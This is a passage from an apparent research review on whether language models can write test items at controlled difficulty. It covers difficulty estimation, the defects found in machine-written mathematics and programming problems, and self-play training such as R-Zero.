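Some of the gain may also come from defective items. The quality score fell by about 0.09 as difficulty rose, and if all the new defects were in the hardest fifth, they would affect nearly half of it. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 random items by hand and found three with wrong answer keys and three with no correct option. Only about 16 of the 80 would have come from the hardest fifth, too few to determine whether defects contributed to the gain.

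One of BenchMaker's published samples looks harder than it is. It describes an architect's irregular balconies, refers to a diagram that doesn't exist, gives the formula 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1 and includes a warning about pitfalls in probability. The solver has to find the probability that a randomly chosen balcony is larger than 8 square metres. Every balcony has an area of 14 square metres, so the answer is 1, and finding it takes only one routine integral.

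### Training a writer on measured difficulty

If the problem is that the writer doesn't know what solvers find hard, training it on solvers' results should help. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Raising the Bar*, using models that are now about two years old. Their system, GETA, writes items that test a model's values. A typical item asks whether "nurse" or "surgeon" better fits a gap in a sentence, and a model fails if it chooses by stereotype. An item counts as difficult if many models respond badly to it.

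Four language models each wrote 20 items at each of 25 requested difficulty levels, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered every item ten times. One of the four was Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on items with measured difficulties. The other three were Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each given ten examples in the prompt. Requested and measured difficulty correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 for the fine-tuned model and between −0.44 and 0.11 for the others.

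General ability can't explain this result, since a small model beat two much larger ones and its own untrained version. The small model had an advantage, though, because the two models that answered the items were among the eight whose responses supplied its training data. The "hard" items also don't necessarily require difficult reasoning. One of the hardest was whether stealing $500 is a reasonable ground for expecting to be fired. All eight models got it wrong, apparently because their answers reflected disapproval of the theft. So GETA is evidence that a writer can learn a scale of difficulty from results, but it has little bearing on whether a model can write problems at the limit of its ability.

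Tomikawa and Uto address that question more directly, using multiple-choice questions about reading passages. They measured difficulty with 77 question-answering programs and trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. In the first, it learned to reproduce about 88,000 teacher-written questions, given the passage and the measured difficulty. The second stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For each passage and requested difficulty, the better output was the question with that difficulty, and the worse was another question about the same passage.

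They also tested GPT-4.1 mini without training it. Its prompt contained up to 30 sets of examples, each with an easy, a medium and a hard question. The table gives the average measured difficulty of each writer's questions.

| Requested difficulty | GPT-4.1 mini, 30 sets of examples | Llama, first stage | Llama, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −1.22 | −1.25 | −1.89 |
| 0.0 | −1.55 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
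| 2.0 | −1.21 | 1.25 | 2.18 |

GPT-4.1 mini wrote easy questions, and their difficulty barely changed with the difficulty requested. By the Rasch formula, the median program would answer a question of difficulty −1.5 correctly about 80% of the time. The results were similar with fewer examples.

Individual questions from the trained writer often missed the requested difficulty, even though its averages look excellent. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average gap between requested and measured difficulty was 1.41 after the first stage and 1.07 after the second. A writer whose questions all had a difficulty of exactly 0 would miss by about 1.5 on average.

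Some of the trained writer's hard questions were probably defective. Across all three levels in the table, GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, found exactly one correct option in 76% of the trained writer's questions, compared with 91% of the teachers' questions. Defects can't be the whole explanation, because among the answerable questions, requests for higher difficulty still produced more questions that required combining several sentences of the passage. The 77 programs were also small by current standards, so a question that most of them got wrong could still be easy for a modern model.

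### Rating exam items for students

Most research on whether models can judge difficulty concerns difficulty for people. Examination boards normally have to try new items on students before using them, which is slow and expensive, so they would like to predict the results instead. Solving an item is a different task from judging how well students will do on it, as *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) notes for programming exams.

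Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, items from four exams with available results from real students. Each model received the items with their correct answers and estimated how difficult students would find them. In a separate test, the models answered the items themselves, and a Rasch model used their right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each item was for models. The second and third columns give correlations with difficulty for students.

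| Exam | Models' ratings, average | Difficulty for models | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32% |

The models' difficulty ratings had an overall correlation of 0.28 with students' results. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models' estimates clustered at the easy end of the scale. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that solves an item easily fails to identify why a student would struggle with it. Telling models to answer as a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

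Li and colleagues also argue that models can't predict their own errors. They paired items a model had answered wrongly with items it had answered correctly, and measured how often it had rated the wrongly answered item as harder. The average was 56%, compared with 50% by chance, and GPT-5 reached 67%. But the models had been rating difficulty for students, and had been shown the correct answers. A model could reasonably rate an item as easy for students and still get it wrong itself, so this is a poor test of self-knowledge.

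*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that part of the problem is where models set the boundaries between difficulty levels. Models sorted items from a college-admission reading and writing test into easy, medium and hard. The researchers scored the results with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalises calling a hard item easy four times as heavily as calling it medium. GPT-4.1 reached 0.578 at its best setting. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on about a thousand items from the same test, reached 0.625. The final comparison used only 217 items, so that gap could be due to chance.

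The newer models rarely labelled an item as hard. Of the 65 hard items, GPT-4.1 labelled 28 as hard, GPT-5.4 three and GPT-5 none. At default settings, GPT-5 still ranked the items by difficulty nearly as well as GPT-4.1 (rank correlations with the true levels of 0.457 and 0.503), but its labels agreed with those levels much less (kappas of 0.198 and 0.447). GPT-5 could partly distinguish harder items from easier ones, but its threshold for "hard" was far too high for students.

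GPT-5's kappa rose to 0.410 at its minimal reasoning setting. In a separate run on a larger set of items, asking it to rate them from a weak student's point of view raised its kappa from 0.136 to 0.433, though the same instruction did little for most other models. Wang and colleagues' study is not independent confirmation of the earlier one, because the two share several authors and apparently most of their reading and writing items.

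### Simulated students

In BenchMaker, having a model take the test worked better than asking for its opinion of the difficulty, and a similar method works for estimating difficulty for people. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. When they asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, the correlation with the real percentages was close to zero. They then had each model play a class of 300 pupils at four skill levels, with every simulated pupil answering every question. Combining the classes from three of Google's open Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades.

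These are the best figures, because Acquaye and colleagues chose the three models for their performance on the same questions. Averaging all ten models they tried still gave 0.72 to 0.74. Giving the simulated pupils varied first names also improved the results, though the reason is unclear.

Differences between the models may explain why this success seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models can't act like weak students. The three Gemma models answered 72% to 83% of the questions correctly when not playing a role, so they made many real mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B answered over 90% correctly and simulated pupils less well. But being a weaker solver isn't enough, because Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% correctly and was among the worst simulators.

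Even the good simulations predicted how many pupils would fail an item much better than which wrong answer they would choose. The most popular wrong answer among simulated pupils matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of items, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. A writer needs this knowledge to invent tempting distractors. Yuan and colleagues found a related limit when they added more options to make BenchMaker's items harder. The gains in difficulty soon stopped, probably because the writer ran out of convincing wrong answers.

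### From students to language models

The correlations from the exam studies don't apply directly to tests for language models. In Li and colleagues' data, an item's difficulty for students was only loosely related to its difficulty for models, and hardly at all on the medical exam. A model that misjudges difficulty for students might therefore still judge it well for other models. The direct evidence is BenchMaker's 0.089, which comes from one small model rating its own language-understanding items.

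For both kinds of solver, training on measured results improves judgement or control of difficulty, and attempting an item gives a better estimate of its difficulty than rating it. Attempts are informative only if the model gets roughly the same items wrong as the intended solvers. A strong model's attempts are therefore little help in judging what pupils find hard, but they could be a good guide to what other strong models find hard, provided the answer keys come from another source.

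The curse of knowledge should make models write items that are too hard, so it can't by itself explain why they write easy ones. If GPT-5 rates a hard exam question as easy, an item it writes to be hard by its own ratings should be very hard for students. The easy items must have another cause, such as imitation of ordinary exercises.

### How much poor judgement could explain

Poor judgement of difficulty is a good explanation for why plain requests achieve so little. Requested and measured difficulty were almost unrelated for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o and negatively correlated for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding examples to the prompt didn't help GPT-4.1 mini. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on measured results followed requests much better, so the improvement there came from information about solvers rather than greater ability. These models are all old by now, and newer ones such as GPT-5.4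 were tested on rating items rather than writing them, so current models may follow requests better than this evidence suggests.

Poor judgement of difficulty alone would make items too hard about as often as too easy, so GPT-4.1 mini's low default difficulty of about −1.5 needs a separate explanation.

These experiments also do not show that better judgement of difficulty would let a writer produce items beyond its own competence. The trained writers learned to hit difficulty targets based on older or smaller solvers, and neither GETA nor Tomikawa and Uto tested whether the writer could solve its own hardest items. BenchMaker comes nearest, because it favours items on which the writer's answers disagree with the key, but a wrong key produces the same disagreement as a hard problem. A better test would give a strong writer the results of solvers as strong as itself, take the answer keys from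 an independent source, and then have the writer attempt its hardest valid items in a fresh context. If it still solved nearly all of them, poor judgement of difficulty could not explain why its items stayed within its competence.

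## What goes wrong in items pushed to be harder

When a developer asks for a harder item, a model that can't tell what solvers find hard usually lengthens the calculation or adds conditions. The resulting item may be valid but merely laborious, or it may be invalid. Many published examples come from MATH², a set of 210 mathematics questions that models drafted and people corrected. Shah, Yu and colleagues built it mainly with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro (*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, 2024). Those models are now several generations old, but the defects are easy to recognise in later work.

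### Long calculation in place of insight

The models often relied on tedious arithmetic to make items harder. One draft asked for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 15⁴ + 16⁴. The solver works out the number, 116,161, and tries small primes until it finds 17 × 6,833. A human editor changed the question to the sum of the two smallest prime factors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number has 24 digits, but the solver doesn't need to compute it. When the exponent is odd, the sum of two powers is divisible by the sum of their bases, here 40, so 2 and 5 are factors. A quick check rules out 3, so the answer is 2 + 5 = 7. A solver that can run code will find both versions easy, so the edit helps only if the test forbids tools.

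Long calculations can also hide a fault. In another draft, the solver has to add up the first 100 terms of a series that comes in numbered sections. The item is wrong, although Shah and colleagues present it as a case of brute force that is technically not wrong. Each section holds numbers that are divisible by the section's own number and by no smaller number except 1. The fourth section is empty, because every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2. A solver reaches this gap at the eleventh term, but someone who only reads the question may never notice it.

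### Piled-up conditions

In CoDiQ, Peng and colleagues had models repeatedly rewrite questions to make them harder, and they show one chain of rewrites in full. The first question is how many selections from a list of numbers have an odd sum.

| Version | Conditions on the sum | Conditions on how many numbers are chosen | Combinations to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | odd | none | 2 |
| Rewrite 1 | odd, remainder 1 when divided by 3 | even | 12 |
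| Rewrite 2 | as before, and remainder 2 when divided by 5 | even, remainder 2 when divided by 4 | 120 |
| Rewrite 3 | as before, with further remainders for 7 and 11 | remainder 2 when divided by 8 | 18,480 |

The solver uses the same method throughout, going through the list once and keeping a table of how many selections give each combination of remainders. Only the size of the table grows. The conditions on the sum even amount to one condition, since an odd number that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5 is a number that leaves 7 when divided by 30.

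The automatic checks worked poorly on this chain. The difficulty check rated the first and third rewrites as harder than their predecessors and the second as no harder. The solvability check then rejected the third as unsolvable, partly because a list of 100,000 numbers would take about 1.8 billion steps. That is too slow for a programming contest, but the question still had a definite answer and a known method.

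Extra conditions can improve a problem if they interact. In one MATH² draft, the task is to find the smallest positive whole number *k* for which *k*³ − *k* is divisible by both 9 and 10 and the digits of *k* add up to a prime. The expression equals (*k* − 1) × *k* × (*k* + 1), and only one of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so that one must be a multiple of 9. Therefore *k* leaves 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and so does the sum of its digits. The smallest prime that fits is 17, and the smallest number whose digits add up to 17 is 89, which also meets the condition about 10. The seemingly arbitrary digit rule, combined with divisibility by 9, rules out every number below 89. The human team had not seen a question like it.

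### Missing and contradictory conditions

*Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (Mittra, 2026) gives a typical example of a physics question with missing information. Someone throws a 1 kg ball at 10 metres per second, and the solver has to find the force applied to it. The force depends on how long the hand pushed the ball, which the question omits.

Contradictions are harder to spot because each condition looks fine alone. A MATH² draft describes a rectangle with an area of 360, where one side is a term of the sequence 5, 12, 19, ... and the other is a term of 10, 13, 16, ... The only terms of the second sequence that divide 360 are 10 and 40, which would make the other side 36 or 9, and neither is in the first sequence. Another draft puts a square inside a quarter-circle garden but makes the square's side equal to the garden's radius, so its far corner falls outside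 the garden.

Peng and colleagues sorted the reasons for about 39,000 failed rewrites. The checker judged two thirds of them unsolvable. Of these, 33% lacked a definition or some other information, 31% had conflicting conditions and 7% needed too much computing. The remaining third were easier than the question they were supposed to improve on, often because the writer had dropped a condition or reduced the range of the numbers. The reasons come from a model's explanations, so individual labels may be wrong. The list doesn't include wrong answer keys because the pipeline produced questions without keys.

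### Wrong answer keys

A good question can come with a wrong answer key. One question in the MATH² work asks for the probability that the product of four die rolls is divisible by 36. The model's answer was 61/2386. Four rolls have 1,296 equally likely outcomes, so the probability in lowest terms can't have a denominator above 1,296. The correct answer is 391/1296. A model checked the item against a list of criteria, judged the reasoning sound and passed it.

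Models also made up answers to impossible questions. One question required the sine of an angle to be 2 or −2, but sines always lie between −1 and 1. The model's solution used 1 and −1 instead, on the grounds that they were the closest possible values.

When a language model writes hard items, its own weaknesses make wrong answer keys more likely. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) describes an attempt to write questions on topics where language models do badly. Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote the questions, was likely to make mistakes on those topics too. The researchers therefore took the keys from DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5, required agreement between models and had people validate the results.

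### How wrong keys pass for difficulty

Wrong answer keys can heavily distort a test score. Suppose a test has 100 items, 30 of which have wrong keys, and a solver would score 90% if all the keys were correct. If its mistakes are unrelated to the faults in the keys and its wrong answers never match a wrong key, it gets credit for 63 of the 70 items with good keys and none of the other 30, so its measured score is 63% instead of 90%.

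Of the 37 apparent failures, 30 (about 81%) were on miskeyed items, and the solver was right on 27 of those. A developer who saw only the score would conclude that the test was much harder than it is.

If a solver's true accuracy is *a* and a fraction *w* of the answer keys is wrong, its measured score is *a*(1 − *w*), and miskeyed items make up a share *w* / (1 − *a*(1 − *w*)) of its apparent failures. The table gives this share for three solvers.

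| Wrong keys | Solver 70% accurate | Solver 90% accurate | Solver 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 27% | 53% | 85% |
| 30% | 59% | 81% | 96% |

A solver's failures become a worse measure of difficulty as the solver improves. If a solver is 98% accurate, most of its recorded failures are false even when only 5% of the test's keys are wrong. This is particularly dangerous for a developer who builds a hard test by keeping the items that a strong model fails. In the example with 90% accuracy, this filtering raises the share of wrong keys from 30% to 81%.

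The two assumptions are rough. Writers probably miskey more of the questions that solvers also find hard. If all ten of the solver's real mistakes fell on miskeyed items, its score would be 70%, and every apparent failure would be on a miskeyed item. But a solver that makes the same mistake as the writer gets credit for it, so some miskeyed items would look solved.

### Eight rounds of "make it more difficult"

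CoDiQ directly tests how much extra difficulty remains after a check for defects. Peng and colleagues ran the rewriting process with two prompts. One was a plain request for a more difficult question. The other, stronger prompt added six strategies, such as turning a problem around so that the solver has to construct an example, disguising a known theorem, or increasing the number of cases to track. For three of the writers, they also ran both prompts without the solvability check. The scores are on their relative difficulty scale of 0 to 100.

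| Writer | Solvability check | Plain prompt | Stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 36.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 50.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 56.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 52.7 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | on | 71.5 | 62.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | on | 68.5 | 78.3 |

Each score ranks a question against the others in the same set of runs, so scores with the check off can't be compared with scores with it on. The useful comparison is between the two prompts within each row.

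The stronger prompt added 10 to 17 points for all three Qwen models without the check, but with it the two larger models gained only 2 to 4 points and Qwen3-8B lost 3.6. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from questions that failed the check. The stronger prompt also shortened Qwen3-8B's chains from an average of 3.4 rounds to 2.4.

GLM-4.6, a flagship model, gained almost ten points from the stronger prompt even with the check on. That fits the idea that a better reasoner can add difficulty without breaking the question, but neither size nor strength reliably predicts the result. Of the nine models tested with the check on, five gained from the stronger prompt and four lost. Qwen3-4B gained seven points, while GPT-OSS-20B, which had the best score under the plain prompt, lost nine.

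Each score averages two estimates of difficulty. For the first, the model Doubao-Seed-1.8 ranks questions by how hard they look. For the second, a small network predicts whether Qwen3-8B will answer correctly, based on that model's internal activity as it starts to answer. The network's predictions were correct on about 73% of held-out cases.

With the solvability check on, the two estimates disagree about whether the stronger prompt made Qwen3-8B's questions harder. Doubao's rating rose from 39.2 to 49.8, but the network's estimate fell from 59.6 to 41.9, and that alone produced the overall decline. Most of GLM-4.6's gain also came from the network. It is safer to conclude that the check removed most of the Qwen models' gains than that the stronger prompt made Qwen3-8B worse.

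Three experts with PhDs then checked 200 questions, some accepted by the pipeline and some rejected. They found 82% of the accepted questions sound and the rest defective, and they agreed with 90% of the rejections. By the formula above, if a solver could answer 90% of the sound questions on a test made from the accepted ones, more than two thirds of its apparent failures would be on defective questions.

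The wrongly rejected questions were too hard for Qwen3-32B, the model that checked them. Peng and colleagues call this the "Verifier Paradox", because the checker treats its own failure to solve a question as evidence that the question has no solution. If one in ten of the roughly 26,000 rewrites in the unsolvable group was valid, the pipeline discarded about 2,600 valid problems, probably including some of its hardest.

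The finished collection also scored far above AIME, an American mathematics competition, on the same two estimates, at 87 against 52. Neither estimate compares answers with a key, so wrong keys can't have inflated the score. Confusing or impossible questions might have, because a ranking by appearance doesn't distinguish deep problems from muddled ones.

### What people had to change in MATH²

The MATH² pipeline tried to make questions harder by combining skills. It prompted a model to write a question that needed two of 114 skills, such as working with prime numbers or finding areas. The model then attempted its own question while looking for flaws, checked it against seven criteria, and answered it four more times. The pipeline dropped any question that got four different answers. People saw the questions only after these steps.

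In one large batch, 46% of GPT-4 Turbo's questions passed the automatic steps, and human reviewers accepted 24% of those they reviewed, for an overall acceptance rate of about 11%. The same calculation gives 4% to 12% for the other three models. Reviewers rejected questions for being wrong or for being too easy, and the published totals don't separate the two, so these figures don't show how many questions were defective.

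Editors also had to change 130 of the 210 accepted pairs of question and solution. They changed only the question in 33 pairs, both parts in 26, and only the solution in 71. Some edits fixed typing errors or unclear wording, some repaired faulty reasoning, and others made the question harder. Some solutions had to change because the question had, but the 71 changed on their own needed corrected reasoning or a clearer explanation, even though models had already checked each item several times.

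Much of the set's difficulty comes from the editors' changes. The table compares the questions they changed with those they left unchanged, and with questions from the hardest of five levels in MATH, the human-written benchmark that supplied the skills.

| Solver | Edited questions | Unedited questions | MATH, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 65.1% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30.0% | 57.7% | 49.7% |
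| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.0% | 69.1% | 67.0% |

All four solvers did worse on the edited questions than on the unedited ones, though there were only about 60 edited questions, so the size of each gap is uncertain. Three of the four did slightly better on the unedited questions than on the hardest level of MATH. The models had drafted questions about as hard as the hardest ones they had seen, and people then made some of them harder.

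The models couldn't reliably solve the questions developed from their own drafts. GPT-4 Turbo answered 48% of them correctly, Claude 3 Opus 41% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 59%. People had checked the answer keys, so these scores are good evidence that the finished items were hard for the models that drafted them. They are much weaker evidence about what the models write unaided, because experts looked for promising questions that the models had got wrong and then made some of them harder still. In The Token Games, where nobody selected or edited the puzzles, models re-solved most of the valid puzzles they had written.

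Shah and colleagues also found that a model's score on MATH² was close to the square of its score on MATH. For example, GPT-4o scored 77.5% on MATH and 60.3% on MATH², and the square of 77.5% is 60.1%. Their explanation is that a solver with an average success rate of *s* on a single skill succeeds with probability *s* × *s* when a question requires two unrelated skills. A question with *k* skills would then have a solve rate of about *s*ᵏ.

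By this rule, combining skills separates average solvers well but soon stops working on strong ones. A solver that succeeds 98% of the time on each skill would answer 96% of two-skill questions and 90% of five-skill questions. Three of the five reasoning models in the study, o1-preview and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, already did clearly better than the square predicted. So adding skills raises difficulty much as adding steps does, by giving the solver more chances to make a mistake.

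### Contest problems checked by two programs

Programming contests allow a stricter check on the answer key. In *AutoCode*, presented at ICLR 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had models write new problems in the style of Codeforces, a popular competitive programming website. The model started from a random existing problem, the seed, and added, removed or changed some of its conditions. It then wrote two programs to solve the new problem. One was fast enough for a contest, and the other tried every possibility, which is slow but hard to get wrong. The system ran both on many test inputs and kept the problem only if their answers agreed.

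This comparison raised the share of fast programs that were correct from 86% to 94% and removed 27% of the problems. If that 27% is a share of all the drafts, as the other two figures imply, then out of every 100 drafts it discarded about 10 with wrong solutions and about 17 with correct ones. A correct fast program can fail the comparison if the slow program or a test is faulty. Some wrong programs also pass, because the slow program can't finish on large inputs and the model may have misunderstood the problem in the same way when writing both programs.

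Reducing wrong keys from 14% to 6% is a considerable improvement, but an apparent failure still isn't reliable evidence that the solver was wrong. For a solver with a true accuracy of 90%, the share of apparent failures that occur on miskeyed items would fall from about 62% to 39%.

Expert competitive programmers estimated the difficulty of the new problems on the Codeforces rating scale, where many problems lie between 800 and 3,000. On average, they put a new problem 334 points above its seed. By the usual rating formula, a contestant with an even chance of solving the seed would have about a 13% chance of solving the new problem. The increase averaged 498 points for problems the experts considered novel and 108 for the rest. These are expert estimates rather than contest results, but the experts also judged whether each problem was solvable, so broken problems don't explain the increase.

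Models mostly made problems harder by combining known algorithms or tricks within an existing framework. The extra difficulty came more often from specialist knowledge or complicated code than from a clever observation. The experts found a novel or creative element in 23% of the problems and considered 3.2% good enough for the leading international contests.

Models were poor at identifying the good problems. Quality ratings from o3 correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.07, although experts agreed with each other at 0.71 and o3 agreed with GPT-4o at 0.72. A model judge would therefore not reliably detect that a problem is laborious rather than deep. Difficulty was a better guide, correlating with the experts' quality scores at up to 0.60, but the correlation dropped to about 0.18 when models estimated the difficulty themselves.

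Even the example of a top-level problem has a mistake in it. The solver receives a grid of zeros and ones, chooses a rectangle of a given size and flips whole rows or columns inside it, using as few flips as possible, until it forms a "portal", with ones along the edges and zeros in the middle. The statement gives the answer for the second sample grid as 5, but the task is impossible there, so the correct output is −1. In every permitted position, the rectangle includes two middle rows that must end up identical. Flipping a column changes both rows, and flipping a row inverts every digit in it, so the two rows can only become identical if they start out identical or exactly opposite, and in the sample they are neither. The answer key, a printed C++ solution, would correctly output −1, but a solver who trusts the sample could spend hours looking for a rule that doesn't exist.

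### Solvable problems that defeated their writer

Zhou and colleagues found through expert grading that about 4.2% of AutoCode's problems were solvable although the writer could not solve them. The graders marked a problem as solvable if it had a definite solution within the time and memory limits, and they judged separately whether the writer's own program was right in its basic approach.

Their published example concerns a town whose road junctions form a tree, so there is exactly one route between any two of them. Two rival chains want to open restaurants, with at most one at each junction. Neighbouring junctions can't have restaurants from different chains, and junctions two roads apart can't have restaurants from the same chain. Each chain must open at least one. The solver has to find the largest possible total number of restaurants and list every way to divide that total between the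 chains.

The problem builds on an older one about the same town, which could be solved by removing one junction and adding up the sizes of the remaining pieces. According to the new problem's notes, the rule about junctions two roads apart stops that method from working. A standard technique still works, in which a program goes through the tree from its outer ends inwards and records, for each number of restaurants from one chain, the most that the other chain can have. With at most 2,000 junctions, this runs well within the time limit, so the experts' verdict is right.

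The writer failed to produce a correct sample answer. The first sample is a row of five junctions, which has room for four restaurants, but the statement gives the maximum as three, divided two and one. One chain can take the first two junctions and the other chain the last two, leaving the third empty. A fifth restaurant won't fit, because three occupied junctions in a row always break one of the rules. The correct output is therefore a single division, two and two.

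So the writer produced a sound puzzle, but the item is invalid because its reference program is wrong. This is true of all of the 4.2% by definition. They become valid items when someone else supplies a correct program. AutoCode's comparison of two programs is designed to discard such problems, and finding them again takes expert labour.

The figure also doesn't measure how often models write problems beyond their ability. It rests on one attempt, which the writer made while producing the problem, and another attempt might succeed. Zhou and colleagues report separately that about 5% of the problems had a solve rate between 10% and 50%. Still, the example is hard to dismiss as a slip, because the writer misjudged a case with five junctions that a person can check by hand.

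### Harder by disguise

A rewrite can also make a problem harder without changing what the solver has to compute. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) started with 12 pairs of standard programming problems, each with an easy version that has a known fast method and a hard version that doesn't. For example, it is easy to check whether a network can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points match, but hard to check with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro reworded the problems for up to ten rounds, stopping early if all four models on a panel failed. A program that solves the original problem had to reproduce every answer, so Gemini couldn't make the models fail by corrupting the task.

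The rewrites replaced textbook wording with a story, stated limits indirectly, put the goal after the conditions, or added constraints that were true but made no difference. The accuracy of twelve models fell from 86.0% on the originals to 56.4% on the final versions for the easy problems, and from 61.4% to 41.9% for the hard ones. Three student programmers inspected 480 rewrites and found 20 (4.2%) unfaithful to the original.

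Defects therefore explain little of the drop. New mathematical ideas also explain little of it, because the underlying tasks are the same. Some of the difficulty lies in reading the problem. Of the programs that crashed, 27.1% misread the input format, and another 46.5% were malformed or cut off. The drop was largest on the easy problems because they had been so familiar to the models. Recognising a familiar problem in an unfamiliar setting is a real skill, but a developer would learn little from these items about whether a model can find new methods.

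### Stronger writers fail differently

The claim that requests for harder items mostly produce defective ones is truer of some models than others. In *Code2Math*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave five models 100 mathematics problems to make harder, ranging from textbook exercises to olympiad questions. The models worked as agents and could run code while they explored possible changes. Each new problem had to pass two checks by the same model, one for a sound solution and one for greater difficulty. The difficulty check scored problems from 1 to 5, and a problem needed at least a 3 to pass. Problems that added only calculation or repetition scored a 2. The table shows the average number of failed attempts in a run.

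| Writer | Failed attempts | Unsound | Not hard enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.55 | 5.71 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 4.11 | 2.65 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 3.10 | 2.08 | 1.02 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 2.57 | 0.78 | 1.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.56 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

Kimi and the two DeepSeek models mostly failed by producing unsound problems, while Seed and Gemini more often produced sound problems that weren't hard enough. Each model checked its own problems, so a strict checker could inflate its count of unsound ones, but strictness doesn't seem to explain Kimi's result. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, confirmed only 74 of the 90 problems that Kimi's checks had accepted, compared with all 98 of Gemini's.

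The accepted problems were harder for most solvers, and this time few were defective. A mathematics postgraduate on the research team reviewed 127 problems that GPT-5.2 had marked as valid and found 126 of them valid. GPT-5.2 at its high setting solved 70% of the original problems and 61% of Gemini's new versions. Guo and colleagues also examined 338 cases in which a solver had solved the original and a person had confirmed that the new version was valid. The solver failed the new version in 166 of them, or 49%. Some of those failures must be due to chance, because the solver had solved the original in every case, so its results could only stay the same or get worse.

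Two of the writers also served as solvers, including on their own problems. The chat version of DeepSeek V3.2 solved 16% of the originals and 19% of its own rewrites. The reasoning version solved 48% of the originals but only 36% of its rewrites, even with up to three attempts at each. As a writer, it could run code and try up to 20 times to produce a problem that passed the checks.

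## Training runs in which a model writes and solves its own problems

The agents in Code2Math could retry a failed rewrite, but they learned nothing from one problem to the next. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In self-play training, a language model writes questions and a copy of the same model attempts them. The writer gets the highest reward for questions that the solver answers inconsistently. This pushes the writer toward hard questions much more strongly than an instruction does, so questions that stayed easy would be strong evidence of a limit on its ability to write harder ones.

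The solver is a copy of the writer, so their abilities have similar limits. Most of these training runs give the writer little or no reward for a question that the solver gets wrong every time. They therefore show whether a writer can write questions at the limit of its ability, but provide less evidence of how far beyond that limit it could go.

### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one model and no training questions. Each round has five steps:

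1. The writer produces mathematics questions. Its prompt asks for ones that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.
2. The solver answers each question ten times. Its most common answer becomes the key, known as a majority-vote key. The prompt also makes the writer supply an answer, but the training doesn't use it.
3. The writer receives a reward based on how many of the ten answers match the key, and training updates the writer.
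4. The updated writer produces 8,000 new questions. A filter keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers match the key.
5. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for any other.

The writer's reward is highest when half the answers agree:

reward = 1 − 2 × |agreement − ½|

If all ten answers are the same, agreement is 1.0 and the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If five match, agreement is 0.5 and the reward is 1. If all ten differ, the most common answer has only one vote, so agreement is 0.1 and the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The writer loses some of this reward if its question resembles others in the same batch. A question from a group of near-duplicates that makes up 30% of the batch, for example, loses 0.3.

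Huang and colleagues aim for one half because the result of an attempt varies most when success and failure are equally likely, and theoretical work links this variance to how much the solver can learn. This reasoning applies to how often the solver is right, but the formula measures how often its answers match each other.

### What disagreement can hide

The question "How many ways can a club of ten choose three officers?" is ambiguous. The answer is 720 if the three posts are different and 120 if they are the same. The table compares this question with two clear but hard ones.

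| Question | The solver's ten answers | Reward | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5 correct, 5 different mistakes | 1 | Correct |
| Hard, with a tempting mistake | 5 make that mistake, 3 correct, 2 other mistakes | 1 | Wrong |
| The club | 5 say 720, 4 say 120, 1 slip | 1 | Arbitrary |

All three earn the full reward, so the writer has no incentive to avoid ambiguity, which is probably easier to produce than real difficulty. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between several solvers, but an ambiguous question can make them disagree too.

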